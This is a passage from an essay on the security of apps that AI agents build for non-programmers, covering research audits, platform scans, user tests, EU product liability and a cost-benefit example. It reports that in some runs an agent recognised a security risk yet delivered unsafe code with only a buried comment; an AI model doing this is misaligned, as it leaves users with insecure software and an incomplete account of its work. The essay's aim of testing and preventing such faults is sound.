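Switching from the weakest model to the mid-range one helped a lot, but switching to the strongest didn't help any further. An employer can't assume that paying for the best model will make its employees' apps safe.

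The detailed technical instructions made things much worse. Deng and colleagues observed that the agent followed them more literally and relied less on its own judgement about security. This is a warning to non-specialists who copy technical instructions from a website to make a request look professional. The secretary would do better to describe who will use the page and what they may see:

> Build a page where members can update their address. Real members will use it, so make it ready for production. Each member may see and change only her own details, except the secretary, who may see and change everyone's.

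The replay runs tested the "ready for production" wording but not the sentences about access. Deng and colleagues do recommend explicit security instructions, and the secretary can also use those sentences as a list of things to test.

Even an 11% rate adds up over a whole project. If the secretary makes ten requests that each have an 11% chance of introducing a fault, and one result doesn't affect the next, the chance of at least one fault is:

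1 − (1 − 0.11)¹⁰ ≈ 0.69, or about 69%

The researchers chose tasks that had already produced a fault, so ordinary requests are probably safer. If 2% of ordinary requests produced a fault, the chance of at least one fault would be 18% over ten requests and 40% over 25. Faults may cluster in the same apps, which would lower these figures. But the researchers counted only the return of the original fault or a similar one, so they would have missed any different fault the agent introduced.

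The result also depends partly on luck. In 22% of the combinations of task and set-up, three identical attempts did not all give the same result. Even if the agent handled a request well for another club, the secretary can't conclude that the request is safe.

In 90 of the 434 runs where the fault returned (20.7%), the agent recognised the risk but delivered the unsafe code anyway, often with a warning or a comment instead of a fix. Someone who never reads code won't see a comment inside it, so Deng and colleagues recommend that the harness stop the agent from finishing while such a risk remains. Until products do this, a user can ask the agent to list every security risk it noticed but did not fix, though nobody has tested how complete that list would be.

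An earlier benchmark on older models also found that working code is often insecure. *Is Vibe Coding Safe?* (Zhao, Wang and colleagues, 2026; first released in December 2025) tested agents on 186 tasks from open-source projects, each involving a feature that human programmers had once built with a security flaw. With Claude 4 Sonnet, 57% of the solutions worked, but only 11.8% both worked and were secure.

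These figures are weak evidence of how often current models fail, because the tasks involved large existing projects rather than new apps, and people had already got every one of them wrong. On the same benchmark, when Zhao and colleagues had agents consider the likely type of flaw, security improved but the share of working solutions fell by 7 percentage points. So after an agent makes a security fix, the secretary should check that members can still log in and pay.

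### How much an automatic scan can catch

Lovable added a security scan in April 2025. According to Palmer, it checked only whether a table had an access rule, not whether the rule worked. A rule that let every member read every address would pass such a scan.

Palmer's example is a paid site that he says a Lovable employee maintained. A month after the scan's release, the site's database seemed to restrict visitors who had logged in. But when he removed the login details from a request, he could read everything in the database and add a record marked as paid. Palmer's employer competed with Lovable, and the scan has since changed. Independent tests of the current scanners are hard to find, so a clean result from one is weak evidence that an app is safe.

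The audit by Deng and colleagues suggests what a more thorough scan could do. Their method found 95.7% of the known flaws in a practice app. On the real apps, the AI auditors reported 2,125 distinct problems, of which the researchers confirmed 1,186, or 56%. If a platform showed non-specialists every report, nearly half would be false alarms or faults that nobody could exploit, and people would soon learn to ignore the warnings and publish anyway.

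Having the agent test whether the attacks would work removed most of the false alarms. The researchers confirmed 92% of the 1,287 problems that remained. The initial audits averaged about 39 minutes of computing time per app. That is too long to repeat after every small change, but it seems reasonable before an app with personal details first goes public.

An employer or a platform can test a scanner by running it on a practice app with planted faults:

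- a table that anyone can read without logging in
- a rule that lets any member read every record
- a table that members cannot read but can change
- a payment key in the code that visitors' browsers receive

They should also run the scanner on a corrected copy of the app. A scanner that reports the same problems in both copies is no help in deciding whether to publish.

### What the platform should block

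Dor Zvi, the chief executive of Red Access, told Axios that his mother builds apps with Lovable and that he doubts she will think about access rules. The platform should therefore stop the most dangerous faults itself. It should refuse to open an app to the public if:

- someone who has not logged in can read or change personal details
- the code sent to visitors contains a secret key
- the login accepts a wrong password, or a fixed one written into the code
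- the code marks a login or access check as unfinished

The first of these is relatively easy to test. Palmer's script sent requests from outside, without access to the projects' code. A platform that runs the database already has a list of every table and can send the same kind of request before publication.

Banning all public data would be a mistake, because the club wants everyone to see its race calendar. The platform can't tell from the code alone whether members should see each other's phone numbers. It could ask the secretary in plain language, write the rule from her answer, and test it with two made-up accounts. This is a proposal that no one has shown to work.

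If the platform blocks an app, the user needs an option other than overriding the block. Lovable already lets people publish an app to invited visitors only, so the secretary could show the committee a version with made-up members while she gets help with the public one.

### What the user can test

The secretary can carry out several useful tests in a browser. She should do this before any real details go into the app, using two made-up members called Anna and Ben:

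1. Check who can visit the app. If only the committee needs it, she should choose invited visitors.
2. Log in as Anna and copy the address of her profile page. Open a private browser window, which doesn't share the login, and paste the address there. The app should ask for a login. Repeat this with the secretary's own pages and any page that downloads the membership list.
3. Log in as Ben in the private window and paste the address of Anna's profile. The app should refuse to show it. If the address of Ben's own profile ends in a number, try the numbers on either side. Then try the secretary's pages as Ben.
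4. Still as Ben, try to change something that only the secretary should control, such as whether he has paid.
5. Log out and try to log in with Anna's email address and a wrong password.
6. Change Ben's name to `<b>Ben</b>` and look at every page that shows it. If "Ben" appears in bold, the app is treating text from visitors as part of its own page, and an attacker may be able to add something harmful.

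The logged-out test can reveal a fault that the secretary would miss while using her own account. The Next Web's *Lovable left thousands of projects exposed for 48 days* describes an education app built with Lovable whose login check let in visitors who had not logged in and blocked those who had, which exposed 18,697 user records.

If any of these tests fails, the app isn't ready to publish. Passing all six is much weaker evidence that it is ready, because the secretary is testing only what the pages show. Wiz found Moltbook's fault by sending requests straight to the database, and an app that passes every test can still answer such requests.

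### What needs a specialist

A security specialist can send those direct requests and read the code behind the pages. For the club, the specialist should check:

- whether the database enforces the access rules for every table, for both reading and changing
- whether older entry points have the same protection as newer ones
- whether a member can change a price or mark a payment as complete
- whether the app handles text and files from visitors safely
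- where the app keeps backups and secret keys

The secretary can save the specialist time by writing down who may see or change each kind of information, and by handing over the two made-up accounts and her test results. A club member who programs for a living could help, but a programmer without security experience may not know what to look for.

If the club can't get such help, it can still put less data at risk. The page could collect names and email addresses but not home addresses, or the secretary could keep the membership list off the site. Deng and colleagues advise treating apps written by agents as prototypes and not casually exposing them to real users.

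A check also applies only to the version the person tested. About 18% of the faults in the audit came from incomplete changes and the side effects of repairs. The secretary should therefore repeat her tests before publishing each new version, even if she only asked the agent to fix an error message.

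## Assigning responsibility for failures the builder could not foresee

A club secretary can do everything within her ability and still publish a page that shows members' addresses to strangers. After Red Access publicised thousands of exposed apps in May 2026, Lovable told Wired, as quoted by Futurism, that "how an app is configured is ultimately the creator's responsibility". Other platforms gave Axios similar answers. Replit's Amjad Masad said people should expect a public app to be accessible, and that users could change the setting with one click. Base44 said the owners of two of the exposed apps had made them public on purpose.

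Deng and colleagues criticise this division of responsibility, though they are writing about AI agents in general and not replying to these companies. An agent does most of the design and programming, often with little technical involvement from the user. Yet the user usually remains responsible for security review and maintenance, which someone without security training is poorly placed to do.

"Responsibility" can mean preventing a failure or paying for the harm afterwards. The secretary can't do most of the preventive work, but the club may still owe its members compensation.

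### What the user knows and what the platform controls

The platforms' best argument is that only the user knows what an app is for, including which of its pages are meant for strangers. Replit publishes a table dividing duties between itself and its customers. It leaves access control to customers because this depends on "context only you have", and argues that the freedom to build anything means users must make some decisions themselves. A platform held responsible for every app might also refuse to host unusual ones.

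This is a good reason for the secretary to decide who may see the membership list, but not for making her check that the database enforces her decision. Similarly, a homeowner tells an electrician where she wants the sockets but isn't usually expected to inspect the wiring.

Replit says it modelled the table on those that cloud-computing companies use. A business that rents cloud servers usually writes its own software or hires someone to write it, so it is reasonable to expect the business to check that software. Replit's agent writes the customer's code, and the table makes Replit responsible for generating it, but the customer is still responsible for verifying that the code is correct and secure.

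The best argument on the other side is that only the platform can change the defaults, and Lovable's *Our response to the April 2026 incident* (2026) shows how much can depend on them. Projects on Lovable's free plan were originally public, and users had to pay to make them private. "Public" meant other people could read a project's code and the user's conversation with the agent. Lovable admits that many users, particularly non-technical ones, thought it meant only that their published site was visible. In May 2025 it stopped enterprise customers from creating public projects, but it did not make new projects private by default for everyone until November.

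Lovable restricted access to the code and conversations of public projects during 2025, but a faulty update in February 2026 reopened them to any logged-in user who had the link. Researchers began reporting this on 22 February, but HackerOne, which sorts such reports for Lovable, closed the reports because Lovable's guidance still described the access as intended. A researcher went public on 20 April, 57 days after the first report, and Lovable fixed the problem within two hours.

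Users could have avoided the exposure by making their projects private, but they had no reason to think they needed to. The incident shows that a platform can sometimes remove a risk for all its users in an afternoon, which millions of users acting separately could not do. However, it involved Lovable's own settings rather than faults in the apps, and a platform may not be able to fix every app as quickly.

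### What the platforms' terms require

Lovable's *Terms of Service* (2026) makes users "solely responsible" for reviewing and validating the AI's output, and responsible for the apps they publish. Most of Lovable's plans don't allow sensitive data such as bank account numbers, government identity numbers or biometric data. A rowing club could easily break this rule by adding a field for bank details so that it can refund members. Users who break the rule must cover Lovable's costs if the data leads to a claim.

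Lovable also limits its total liability to what the customer paid in the previous twelve months, except where the law forbids this. The maximum is $600 for a business paying $50 a month and nothing for the secretary on the free plan. Courts in the US state of Delaware decide disputes under Delaware law, and customers give up jury trials and class actions.

Under Base44's *Terms of Service* (2026), the customer is responsible for access settings even if Base44's own default makes an app or its data public, and accepts that the defaults may not suit a particular use. Wix, which runs Base44, accepts no liability towards the people who use a customer's app. The terms also forbid customers from probing or scanning the platform, or any network connected to it, for weaknesses. A customer who hires a specialist to test an app hosted on Base44 should therefore get the company's written permission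 first.

A volunteer may not be able to tell whether she is allowed a paid account. Base44's terms limit paid accounts to a "trade, business, craft, or profession". The company's summary of the changes, *Terms of service update June 2026* (2026), says the paid service is intended for "businesses and organizations", which seems to include a rowing club. If the two conflict, the terms apply.

Replit's table is more detailed, which makes it possible to compare each duty with what the secretary could do:

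| Duty that Replit gives the customer | Could the club secretary do it? |
|---|---|
| Tell the agent who should have access to what | Yes, because she knows the club |
| Choose whether the app is private, password-protected or public | Yes, if she understands the options |
| Write a privacy notice for members | Probably, with a good template |
| Approve the agent's sensitive actions | Only where she can judge the consequences |
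| Fix weaknesses that Replit detects in outside software the app uses | Only by asking the agent |
| Verify that the code is correct and secure | No |
| Test the app's security as an attacker would | Only the simplest tests |
| Receive and assess researchers' reports of faults | She could receive them but not assess them |

Replit takes care of encryption, backups and the security of its own servers. It advises customers to read the agent's code, especially where the code handles logins and personal data. That advice is sensible for a programmer but gives the secretary no way to meet her duty.

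Platforms have sometimes promised more than their terms suggest. Semafor's *The hottest new vibe coding startup Lovable is a sitting duck* reports that in April 2025 Lovable told users in a series of posts that sites built with it were "pretty much guaranteed to be secure". The posts also warned that a badly configured database could expose data, and suggested a human security review for sensitive data. A non-specialist could easily remember only the promise.

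Lovable disputes the catalogue entry on missing access rules in its apps on the grounds that each customer accepts responsibility for protecting their app's data, according to *CVE-2025-48757* (2025), a version of the entry from INCIBE, Spain's national cyber-security institute. That acceptance may affect who pays for a fault, but it doesn't change whether the agent wrote it.

### When the law makes a software maker pay

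The club's members never agreed to Lovable's terms, so those terms do not bind them. In the EU, some people harmed by software will soon have a claim that no contract can remove. *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024) requires member states to make manufacturers pay for damage caused by defective products, including software. The injured person has to prove that the product was defective and caused the damage, but not that the manufacturer was careless.

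The new rules cover products first supplied or used commercially after 8 December 2026. The European Union's *Corrigendum to Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2026) changed the date from 9 December.

Software counts as a product whether it runs on the user's own computer or over the internet. The Directive's preamble, as Lexaris reproduces it, treats the developer of an AI system as a manufacturer. It also says that the rules should not apply to "the mere source code of software". An app builder might therefore argue that it supplied only code, though a company that also hosts and runs the finished app would find this harder to argue.

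The Directive's articles do not specify who counts as the manufacturer of an app that a customer describes and an agent writes. A manufacturer can be anyone who develops a product, has it designed, or puts their own name on it. The platform might fit the first description and the customer the other two. If both are liable for the same damage, the injured person can claim the full amount from either.

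Several of the provisions bear directly on failures that a non-specialist could not foresee:

- **Ignorance is not a defence.** A manufacturer can escape liability by proving that nobody could have discovered the defect given the state of scientific and technical knowledge at the time. Programmers have long known about broken access control, so a business owner who had never heard of it would probably gain nothing from this.
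- **The intended users matter.** To decide whether a product is defective, a court considers how the maker presented it, how people will foreseeably use it, and the needs of the group it is meant for. Lovable's own figures put 80% of its builders in non-technical roles, so it would struggle to argue that it expected them to read the code.
- **Courts can ease the burden of proof.** If technical complexity makes a defect excessively difficult to prove, a court must presume it once the injured person shows that it is likely. The manufacturer can then try to prove otherwise.
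- **An attacker's involvement does not reduce the bill.** A manufacturer owes the injured person the full amount even if someone else's act contributed to the damage.

Despite these advantages for claimants, the Directive will do little about exposed data, the most common serious fault in vibe-coded apps. It covers only death, injury, medically recognised psychological harm, damage to private property, and the destruction or corruption of data that people don't use for work. Only individuals can claim, so a company that loses its records gets nothing under the Directive.

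| Failure | Does the Directive cover the harm? |
|---|---|
| A membership page shows members' addresses to strangers | No, unless it leads to harm on the list, such as a medically recognised illness |
| A local agent deletes a family's photographs | Yes, if the agent was defective |
| An agent deletes a company's customer database | No |
| A calculator gives double the safe load for a scaffold, and a worker is hurt | Yes, if the calculator was defective |

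### A building firm and a rowing club

Suppose a small building firm in the EU has an agent write a scaffold calculator for its own staff. Under EU rules, a business that develops a product for its own use can be a manufacturer even if it never sells the product, and its first commercial use of the product counts as putting it into service. If the calculator overstates the safe load and a worker is hurt, the worker may have a claim against the firm.

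The worker might also have a claim against the app-building platform, which could not use its terms to limit what it owes the worker. But if the employer pays the worker and then tries to recover some of the money from the platform, national law will govern that claim, and the platform may try to rely on the limit in its terms. An employer who thinks of a vibe-coded tool as a private experiment could therefore end up with most of the cost.

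The rowing club's case is less clear. The rules cover products that someone supplies or uses "in the course of a commercial activity". A volunteer's page for fellow members may fall outside them, although the club collects subscriptions through it. The secretary would have to prove that she never put the page on the market or into commercial service. The specific exclusion for non-commercial software covers only free and open-source software, which anyone may use, change and share.

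An app can be commercial even if it is free. The *EU Product Liability Directive 101 chart* (2024) from IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, notes that supplying software in exchange for personal data can count as commercial activity. Lovable's free plan is also part of a business, so Lovable could be liable as a manufacturer even if the secretary is not.

Other laws still apply to the members' leaked addresses in the European Union, including the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main data-protection law, and national rules on negligence and contracts. Replit's table makes the customer responsible for complying with the GDPR, and Lovable requires customers to have a lawful basis for the data they process. These agreements divide the work between a platform and its customer, so the club can't use them to answer a member's complaint.

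### Giving each duty to someone who can perform it

The platform, the employer and the user can each prevent different failures. The following division gives each duty to the party best able to carry it out:

| Duty | Who | Why |
|---|---|---|
| Keep new projects and apps private until the user opens them | Platform | Only the platform can set the default |
| Turn the user's access rules into database rules and test them | Platform | Its agent writes the code, and it often runs the database |
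| Keep secret keys out of public code and replace default passwords | Platform | It can check these automatically |
| Pass on reports of faults and take dangerous apps offline | Platform | It knows who owns the app and controls the hosting |
| Decide which staff may build apps, and with what data | Employer | It knows what its records contain |
| Pay for a specialist when an app needs one | Employer | It has a budget and benefits from the app |
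| Keep a list of apps with a named person for each | Employer | Staff leave, but their apps stay online |
| Say what the app is for and who may see which data | User | Nobody else knows |
| Leave out data that the app doesn't need | User | She chooses what to collect |
| Try the app with made-up people and stop using it if something looks wrong | User | This takes knowledge of the subject, not of programming |
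| Tell people when their data has leaked | User or employer | They have the relationship with those people |

Deng and colleagues recommend much of what the platform should be responsible for. They want agents to check necessary but unstated security requirements throughout a project, and to verify before publication that secret files are not public and default passwords have been replaced. They also note that in conventional software development, requirement checks, code review and release approval can each catch a fault that an earlier stage missed. A non-specialist working alone has none of these stages, so the platform has to supply them.

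Platforms also need researchers' cooperation to pass on reports. After the Red Access findings, Lovable and Base44 complained to Axios that they could not investigate because they had not received the addresses of the affected apps. A researcher who finds an exposed app should send its address to the platform, and the platform should contact the owner in plain language. If the owner doesn't reply and the app is exposing personal details, the platform should take it offline, because waiting harms the people in the database more than it harms the owner.

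Employers should first decide who may open an account. If an employee signs up with a work email address, Lovable may let the organisation's administrators manage the account, and Base44 may treat the organisation as the account's owner and the employee as acting on its behalf. The employer could then become responsible for an app that no manager has seen. Schools also have to consider permission from a parent or guardian, which Lovable requires for anyone under 18.

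The rowing club has no employer. Its committee can decide what data to collect and who looks after the page, but it may have no money for a specialist. The platform can't make up for the lack of one by requiring the secretary to accept a longer agreement. If nobody can perform a duty the app requires, the club should change the app, for example by removing the home addresses.

The same division should decide who pays. The platform should pay if the secretary tells it that only she may see the membership list and the database shows the list to everyone, but the club should pay if she says the list may be public. The platform would need to record its questions and her answers, and give her a copy. That record would also help a court or an insurer. This proposal goes beyond the Directive, and no platform is known to accept liability on this basis.

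### Objections to this division

A platform would have to pay for the checks, and many of its users pay nothing. Deng and colleagues used 2.85 billion tokens, the small units of text that a model processes, to audit 200 apps, or about 14 million tokens per app. If a million tokens cost $1 on average, such an audit would cost roughly $14 per app, not counting the cost of reviewing the results. That is affordable for a business but too much to spend on every free project. A platform could run cheap tests on every app, such as requesting each table without logging in, and charge for a full audit when an app will hold personal details. Some free users would then have to pay or keep their apps private.

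Users may also become careless if they know that someone else will pay, which is one reason to leave them with some duties. But making the secretary liable for the database rules wouldn't make her any better at checking them. It might make her give up the project, which would be a loss unless the app was dangerous.

Assigning responsibility based on ability could reward people for staying ignorant. An employer might avoid learning about its staff's apps, and a platform might stop scanning for faults so that it never finds any. Responsibility therefore has to depend on what a party could reasonably do, even if it chose not to. A platform that writes the code and hosts the database can clearly test the access rules. It is harder to say how much a ten-person company should know about software security, and courts or regulators would probably have to decide case by case.

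Users can also give false or careless answers. A secretary in a hurry might tell the platform that her app holds no personal details and then add a form that collects them. The platform could detect a new field called "home address" and repeat the question, but it could not catch every mistake. It should not have to pay when a user deliberately misleads it.

The division of responsibility is weakest for apps that leave the platform. A user can have a local agent write an app and then publish it through an unrelated hosting company. The agent's vendor never sees the live database, and the host may know nothing about how the app works. The vendor can build security checks into the harness, and the host can test whether strangers can read the data, but neither can compare the owner's instructions with what the app does online. A non-specialist who builds this way takes on duties that a hosted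 app builder could have performed, perhaps without realising it.

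## Weighing the benefits of wider access against hidden risk

Stopping the club secretary from building the page would be the surest way to spare her duties she cannot perform. Whether that would be worthwhile depends on what she and the club would lose, and researchers know much less about the benefits of such apps than about their faults.

### What people who cannot program have gained

In the survey by Fawzy and colleagues, non-developers agreed strongly that vibe coding let them build software they could not have built otherwise. Their median answer was 5 on a five-point scale, compared with 4 among novices and 3 among professionals. Many of their tools would probably not exist without AI. But nobody inspected the tools. The survey also covered only people who vibe code, so it may have missed many who had tried it and given up.

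Most of the non-developers used vibe coding for hobbies (65%) or personal projects (56%), while 28% used it for work. Enjoyment and convenience are real benefits, but they are hard to weigh against a stranger's loss of privacy.

*Vibe coding for clinicians* (Ong, Livingstone and colleagues, 2026) describes a calculator for eye clinics that works out how many weeks have passed since a patient's last injection. It took less than 15 minutes to build and, by the clinicians' own estimate, saves about 30 seconds per patient. At that rate, a clinic with 30 patients would recover the building time in one session. However, someone reviewed the code by hand, which a non-specialist could not do.

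Their other example might do more good. The Cataract Calendar, a prototype built with Lovable, produces a printable schedule of eye drops for patients recovering from surgery. Monitoring studies that Ong and colleagues cite found that patients took only about half their doses on average. The clinicians still have to test whether the calendar helps patients take more of them.

The evidence for teachers and school staff is a single story. *Vibe Coding with Google AI Studio Case Study* describes a woman who built an app for managing school trips, which she and her colleagues needed at work. She built it during an online course on Google's AI tools, in which she produced more than 20 pieces of work. Her success is therefore better evidence of what a beginner can do with some training than of what someone can do when opening an app builder for the first time.

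The case for small firms and disabled people also rests mostly on reasoning. Azad and Chugh (2026), in *'Vibe coding' is fun and easy, but there's a major catch*, write that small organisations can explore ideas that might otherwise never get built, but they don't say how often this happens. A disabled person who cannot use a standard booking page could ask an agent for one that works by voice. Ong and colleagues explain that such needs go unmet because many problems are too specialised for a company to profit from solving them. That is plausible, but none of the figures above covers small firms or disabled people separately.

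*Vibe Coding in Software Development* (2026), a literature review, drew on 144 sources for its question about audiences and tasks, and 78% of them described vibe coding for novices or non-programmers. The review reports no finding on how these people differ from experts, because it recorded whom each source addressed but did not compare the groups.

People may also hope to learn programming along the way. In Fawzy and colleagues' survey, novices mostly agreed that they used vibe coding to learn new languages or tools, but non-developers were neutral. *A meta-analysis of the effect of generative AI on productivity and learning* (2026) warns that skills people develop with AI may not last once they work without it. Fawzy and colleagues also found that people who wrote more code on their own checked the AI's code more often, but they found no such link for longer or heavier use of vibe coding.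 After a year of building apps, the secretary may therefore have useful software but be little better able to judge it.

### Why more code has not meant much more finished software

Vibe coders mention speed more than any other benefit. It accounted for 62% of the motives reported in *Vibe Coding in Practice*, compared with 14% for being able to build software at all and 11% for learning. The best measurements of speed come from people who could already program.

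In *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) studied more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, comparing those who adopted AI tools with others who had been similarly active a year earlier. Adopting the full range of tools, from autocomplete to agents that work alone, raised coding activity by as much as 180%. The number of projects rose by 50% and releases of finished software by only 30%. Eastwood adds in *AI boosts worker productivity* that the researchers did not estimate how agents that work alone affect releases, because those agents cannot release software themselves.

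The researchers also looked at four marketplaces, including Apple's and Google's app stores. The number of new apps had risen since mid-2025, but total use of new apps in their first three months had not. A growing share of new apps failed to reach a modest audience. The extra apps may be poor, or people may not have found them yet.

We can learn little about the secretary from these results. Every developer in the GitHub study had saved code there before adopting the tools, and the researchers excluded Replit and Lovable because those products are mainly for non-developers. The marketplace figures would also leave out her page, since she publishes it to a web address. Downloads aren't a good measure of its value either, because a page that only 140 members use can still save the club a lot of work.

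The reason for the drop from 180% to 30% matters more to her. Writing code is only one stage, and people still have to review, test and launch the result. Demirer and colleagues describe this with an elasticity of substitution (σ), which measures how easily one input can replace another. They estimate it at 0.25 for AI output and human effort, meaning that extra code is a poor replacement for human work. In their model, if an unlimited amount of code reached a stage where people did no extra work, output at that stage would grow by a factor of:

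(1 − θ)^(σ/(σ − 1))

Here θ is the percentage by which output rises when the incoming work rises by 1%. If θ were 0.5, a value chosen for illustration, the factor would be 0.5^(−1/3), or about 1.26, so even unlimited code would raise output by only about 26%.

A non-specialist can avoid much of this delay by skipping the review. The secretary may therefore get her page online faster than a professional would, partly because she does not spend time looking for faults as a professional would.

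### What happened with spreadsheets

Millions of people without training have built their own software before. In the 1980s, personal computers let office workers write spreadsheets without waiting for a programmer. Powell, Baker and Lawson (2009), in *Errors in Operational Spreadsheets*, audited 50 spreadsheets, most of them used by companies and other organisations. They found errors in 47 (94%). In 43 (86%), errors gave wrong results, and these errors affected 0.87% of the formulas.

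An earlier estimate put the share of faulty spreadsheet formulas at 5.2%. Powell and colleagues found that most of its data came from a study that had counted auditors' queries about early drafts. Without that study, the estimate fell to 1.3%. Early figures for vibe-coded apps may need similar corrections.

To measure the effects of such errors, the same researchers audited 25 more spreadsheets with the help of the people who had made them. They report 117 confirmed errors, 47 of which had no effect on the results (Powell, Lawson and Baker, 2008, *Impact of Errors in Operational Spreadsheets*). Of the 66 errors whose effect they could express as a percentage, 47 changed a result by less than 10%. The largest error changed a figure by more than $100 million, but the study does not show how much money anyone lost because of it.

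The researchers had the impression that people were no more careful when more was at stake. A spreadsheet for a medical practice's staff rota was nearly perfect, although a mistake would have caused little more than an awkward shift. Spreadsheets that a financial firm used to calculate billions in tax were hard to understand and prone to errors. An employer therefore can't assume that staff will test an app more thoroughly because it matters more.

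*Do Spreadsheet Errors Lead to Bad Decisions?* notes that, with error rates this high, one might expect frequent bad decisions and heavy spending on quality control. Yet nobody needed a licence to use a spreadsheet. The blog post *Spreadsheet Errors* quotes Raymond Panko, who studied the subject for years, on a corporate officer who accepted the error rates but considered full inspection impractical. Some of the people whose spreadsheets Powell and colleagues audited said that a wrong result was "close enough". People probably tolerated the errors because spreadsheets were too useful to give up, many of the errors did no harm, and the organisation that made a mistake often bore the consequences.

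Spreadsheets did become subject to controls where mistakes could mislead people outside the company. *Sarbanes-Oxley* (2008), named after a US law on companies' financial reporting, warns that faulty spreadsheets can together amount to a serious weakness in a company's controls. Accountants could still use spreadsheets, but companies were accountable for those used to prepare their published accounts.

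### Where the comparison fails

A spreadsheet stays on the office computer until someone sends it, whereas a public app answers requests day and night from strangers, some of whom are looking for faults.

An ordinary spreadsheet doesn't act on its results. If it shows that a member owes £400 instead of £40, a treasurer may notice before asking for the money. An agent with access to the mailbox could send the demand before anyone sees the figure. Whoever made the spreadsheet also typed or copied the formulas, so they have a better chance of explaining a strange result than someone who has never read the code.

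App builders have one advantage over early spreadsheet programs, because a company that hosts an app can test it before publication and correct a bad default for all its customers at once. The maker of an early spreadsheet program could not see what people typed into it. The spreadsheet precedent is therefore a weak argument for letting people publish without checks, though it is a good one for letting them build things for themselves.

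### Three positions on access

Supporters of open access start from the principle that adults may take their own risks. *Vibe Coding with Google AI Studio Case Study* comes close to this position. It concludes that vibe coding tools, used well, let non-programmers get the apps they need without expert help, despite significant mistakes. Platforms that say creators are responsible for how their apps are configured also lean toward this position.

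The principle works well for someone whose household-budget app miscounts their own spending, but badly for the club, whose database may include emergency contacts who don't know the page exists. It also assumes that people know what risk they are taking, and the experiments with planted faults give little reason to believe they do.

A more practical argument for open access is that people who are refused it may do something riskier. If Lovable turned the secretary away, she might email the membership list around the committee or use a tool with fewer checks. A restriction protects the members only if what she does instead is safer.

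The case for restricting access is that strangers bear the loss and cannot consent to it. Ong and colleagues take this view of high-stakes medical tools, arguing that nobody without technical knowledge or help should rely on vibe coding alone where a failure could harm patients. Deng and colleagues extend this caution beyond medicine, advising people to treat apps written by agents as prototypes. Both groups leave room for people to experiment.

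The lack of consent is a strong reason to restrict what people publish and whose data they use, but a weak reason to keep non-specialists away from agents altogether, since most of those in the survey used vibe coding for hobbies and personal projects. A ban may also lead people to hide the work. Ong and colleagues warn about "shadow IT", tools that staff use without their institution's oversight. If a hospital forbids all vibe coding, its staff could still use some of the same tools, and the hospital would have no chance to review them.

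The third position is open access with safe defaults. Fawzy and colleagues want tools to give less experienced users more help by pointing out errors, explaining the code and showing where the AI is uncertain. Azad and Chugh support vibe coding for personal tools and prototypes, but say that apps handling personal information, payments or business operations need careful testing, whether a person or an AI wrote the code.

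This position keeps most of the benefit, because a household-budget app would rarely run into the limits. But it depends on defaults that work, and there is little independent evidence that most of them do. Users may not demand them. When Fawzy and colleagues asked what would make AI-written code easier and safer to use or trust, reliability was the most prominent theme, and safety, privacy and control of risk was the least common. A vendor competing for these users has more reason to make apps work than to make them safe, so employers or regulators may have to require the defaults.

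Of the three, open access with safe defaults fits the evidence best if the platform can stop an app from exposing people's data. If it can't, the argument from consent supports restricting publication.

### What to compare the app with

Professionals also publish software with faults, including those in Zhao and colleagues' benchmark and the Lovable update that reopened users' projects. *What We Know; What We Think* (2008) puts human error rates in complex mental tasks at about 2% to 5%, so a perfect page is the wrong comparison for the secretary's. The audit of 200 published apps covered only agent-written apps, so it cannot show how much safer a professional's version would be.

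A professional may not be the right comparison anyway, because many clubs could never afford one. What matters is what the secretary would otherwise do:

| Alternative | What it costs the club | What could still go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Keep a spreadsheet and email it to the committee | The secretary's time | She sends the list to the wrong person, or someone loses a laptop |
| Pay for a ready-made membership service | A subscription, and features that may not fit | A breach at the service exposes many clubs at once |
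| Hire a developer | A fee, now and for later repairs | The developer misses a fault |
| Do without the app | The secretary's time and some convenience | Records go out of date |

If a ready-made service does the job well, the secretary's own app saves her only the subscription fee. The benefit is larger if nothing on the market suits the club.

### A break-even calculation

All the figures in this example are invented. Suppose the membership app saves the secretary time worth £2,000 a year. It holds data on 300 people, counting former members and emergency contacts, and each of them would lose £50 in a breach. A breach would therefore cost £15,000 in total. The app breaks even when the yearly chance of a breach is:

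yearly benefit ÷ (number of people × loss per person) = £2,000 ÷ £15,000 ≈ 13%

Below 13%, the expected benefit is larger than the expected loss. Changing one part of the example at a time gives very different results:

| Version of the app | Yearly benefit | Cost of a breach | Break-even chance per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data on 300 people | £2,000 | £15,000 | 13% |
| The same, after £800 of the secretary's time on repairs | £1,200 | £15,000 | 8% |
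| The same, when a £300 service would save as much time | £300 | £15,000 | 2% |
| Data on five people | £2,000 | £250 | None |
| No personal data | £2,000 | £0 | None |

With five people, even if a breach were certain every year, it would cost less than the app saves. If the app holds no personal data, no privacy is lost, but the app could still do harm in other ways, such as by giving the wrong time for a race.

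The comparison with a ready-made service changes the answer most. The 2% in that row is the extra risk the club can accept on top of the risk of a breach at the service. Counting the risk of the alternative can also favour the app. If the emailed spreadsheet already has a 5% yearly chance of exposing the same data, and the app would replace it, the app breaks even at a yearly chance of about 18%.

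Over five years, a yearly chance of 13.3% adds up to about a 51% chance of at least one breach.

### What the calculation hides

The calculation treats the club as if it were one person. If the yearly chance of a breach is 5%, the expected loss is £750, so the app appears to be worth £1,250 a year. But the secretary gets the free time worth £2,000, while the other people in the database bear nearly all of the £750 loss. If she uses the time to run more events, members share the benefit, but the emergency contacts still get nothing.

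If the secretary considered only her own interests, the risk would hardly deter her. She is one of the 300 people, so a breach would cost her £50, and even with a breach every year she would still be £1,950 ahead. Requiring the club to compensate people would make their losses count in the decision again, provided the club had £15,000 to pay them.

The £50 is also an average, which can make an app look acceptable even when it would be disastrous for one person. Most members might lose only a few minutes to unwanted emails, but a member hiding from a violent former partner could lose far more than any sum in the table.

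Whether the app does more good than harm depends on the yearly chance of a breach, which the secretary has no good way to estimate. The app is worth £1,700 a year overall if that chance is 2%, but does £2,500 more harm than good if it is 30%, and the two versions could look identical on her screen. Security audits don't measure this chance either, because they count faults or exposed data at one time, not how often someone finds and uses them over a year.

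She has much more control over what a breach would cost. Suppose she removes home addresses, phone numbers and emergency contacts, keeping only the 140 members' names and email addresses, and this reduces the loss to £5 per member. A breach would then cost £700. If the app still saved her £2,000 of time, or only £1,000, it would be worth having even if a breach were certain.

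## Setting access levels by user and by stakes

Anyone who sets access should first limit the harm a failure could do, and only then consider how well the user would handle one.

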